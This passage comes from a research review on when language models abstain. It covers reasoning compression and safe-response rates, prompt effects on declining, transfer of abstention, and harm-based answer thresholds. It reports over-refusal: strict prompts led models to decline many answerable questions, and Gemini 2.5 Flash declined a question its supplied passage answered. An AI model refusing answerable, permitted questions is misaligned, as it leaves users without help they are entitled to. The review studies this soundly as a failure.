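and anything above 1 counts as a net benefit. After one method halved the reasoning of QwQ-32B-Preview, its rate of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, yet it scored 1.02.

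The researchers trained their own variant with direct preference optimization on pairs of responses in which people or models had preferred the shorter one. On two sets of mathematics problems, this made Qwen3-8B's reasoning 19.3% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. The model recognised missing answers about as often as before, and its multilingual accuracy hardly changed. The share of safe responses fell by 3.8 points, much less than with L1 but about the same as with TokenSkip. On the harder AIME problems, the variant wrote 4.5% to 6.7% more than the original, so the training may shorten reasoning only on easier questions. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the chosen pairs from that of the training method.

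These measurements show that there is less text to read, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found that SURE didn't make models mention missing information later. None of the measurements show whether people find shorter reasoning harder to check or how many mistakes they would catch.

### When the instruction disappears

In most of these experiments, the prompt told the model that it could abstain. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model would still abstain without being told this. They trained it on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without the instruction, it abstained on none of the unanswerable questions.

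The model probably never abstained on training prompts that lacked the abstention instruction, so GRPO had no abstentions to reinforce there. If so, SFT on written examples of abstaining without the instruction might help, but the researchers did no SFT. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt of any product that relies on abstention.

Adding or moving an instruction can also change how often a model declines to answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three models that had not been trained to abstain, using questions that the accompanying image couldn't answer. An instruction to decline when the image lacked evidence raised the share of declined questions by 19 to 45 percentage points. Moving that instruction from before the question to after it raised the share by 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but lowered it by about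 8 points for the other two models. They also found that training could produce responses that decline and attempt an answer at the same time, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

A stricter prompt can make models decline almost every unanswerable question, but also far too many answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt that told six models to answer only from a supplied passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the usual prompt, which let the models use their own knowledge, the models declined 5% to 19% of the answerable questions.

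Abstention has transferred better to new kinds of question. After Wang and colleagues' main training run, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of FActScore's biography requests and MiMo-7B about 20%, although both had learned to abstain on short questions. The Trust-Align models abstained often on Minecraft questions with a prompt they hadn't been trained on, but that prompt also asked them to acknowledge missing information. Shi and colleagues' models learned from mathematics and then declined unanswerable factual questions, but their prompt also gave them permission to decline. A model can therefore abstain on new subjects and in longer answers, yet stop abstaining when the prompt doesn't mention the option.

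### A threshold for each use

How sure a model should be before answering depends on how much harm an error would do and who would bear it. One question in the Minecraft test asks which creature would make an attacking cave spider run away. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer, although the first passage it had received states that cave spiders are scared of armadillos. If a player had asked this, a wrong answer would have wasted a little of their time and the needless abstention would have left them to search for the answer, so either mistake would have done little harm, and only to the player.

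Suppose a father asks whether his daughter can take a painkiller with her other medicine. If the model wrongly says yes, the harm falls on the child, who didn't ask the question. If it needlessly abstains, the father has to call a pharmacist. If he can't reach one, he may guess whether the painkiller is safe, or his daughter may spend the night in pain.

The table applies the earlier threshold formula to these cases. The values are invented for illustration, and a correct answer is worth 1 in each case.

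| Question | Abstention | Wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave spider | 0 | −0.25 | 20% |
| Medicine, pharmacist available | 0 | −50 | 98% |
| Medicine, nobody to ask | −5 | −50 | 88% |

A model that is 90% sure should answer the player's game question but refer the father to the pharmacist. If it used the 98% threshold for everything, it would decline most game questions that involve any doubt. If it used 20% for everything, it could give medical advice that is usually wrong. Even for the same medical question, the right threshold depends on whether the user can ask someone else, which the model often won't know. The company running the service normally sets the threshold, but the child is harmed if it is too low.

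Training a separate model for each use may not give much control over how often it abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* retrained TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. Wei and colleagues saw abstention more than double over the same range, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the questions. With selective answering, an operator can use one model and set a different threshold for each service. The method of He and colleagues, which trains a model to follow a threshold in the prompt, offers similar control but often falls short of the requested accuracy.

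An operator may find it easier to decide how many correct answers to give up. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method for models that also accept images. The operator limits the share of previously correct answers that abstention may remove. With a limit of zero, the method correctly abstained 67.9% of the time. A limit of 0.5% raised this to 80.6%, which many services would consider worthwhile. After the model was trained further to improve its answers, the same two limits gave only 61.9% and 74.1%, so an operator would need to retest the setting after each model update.
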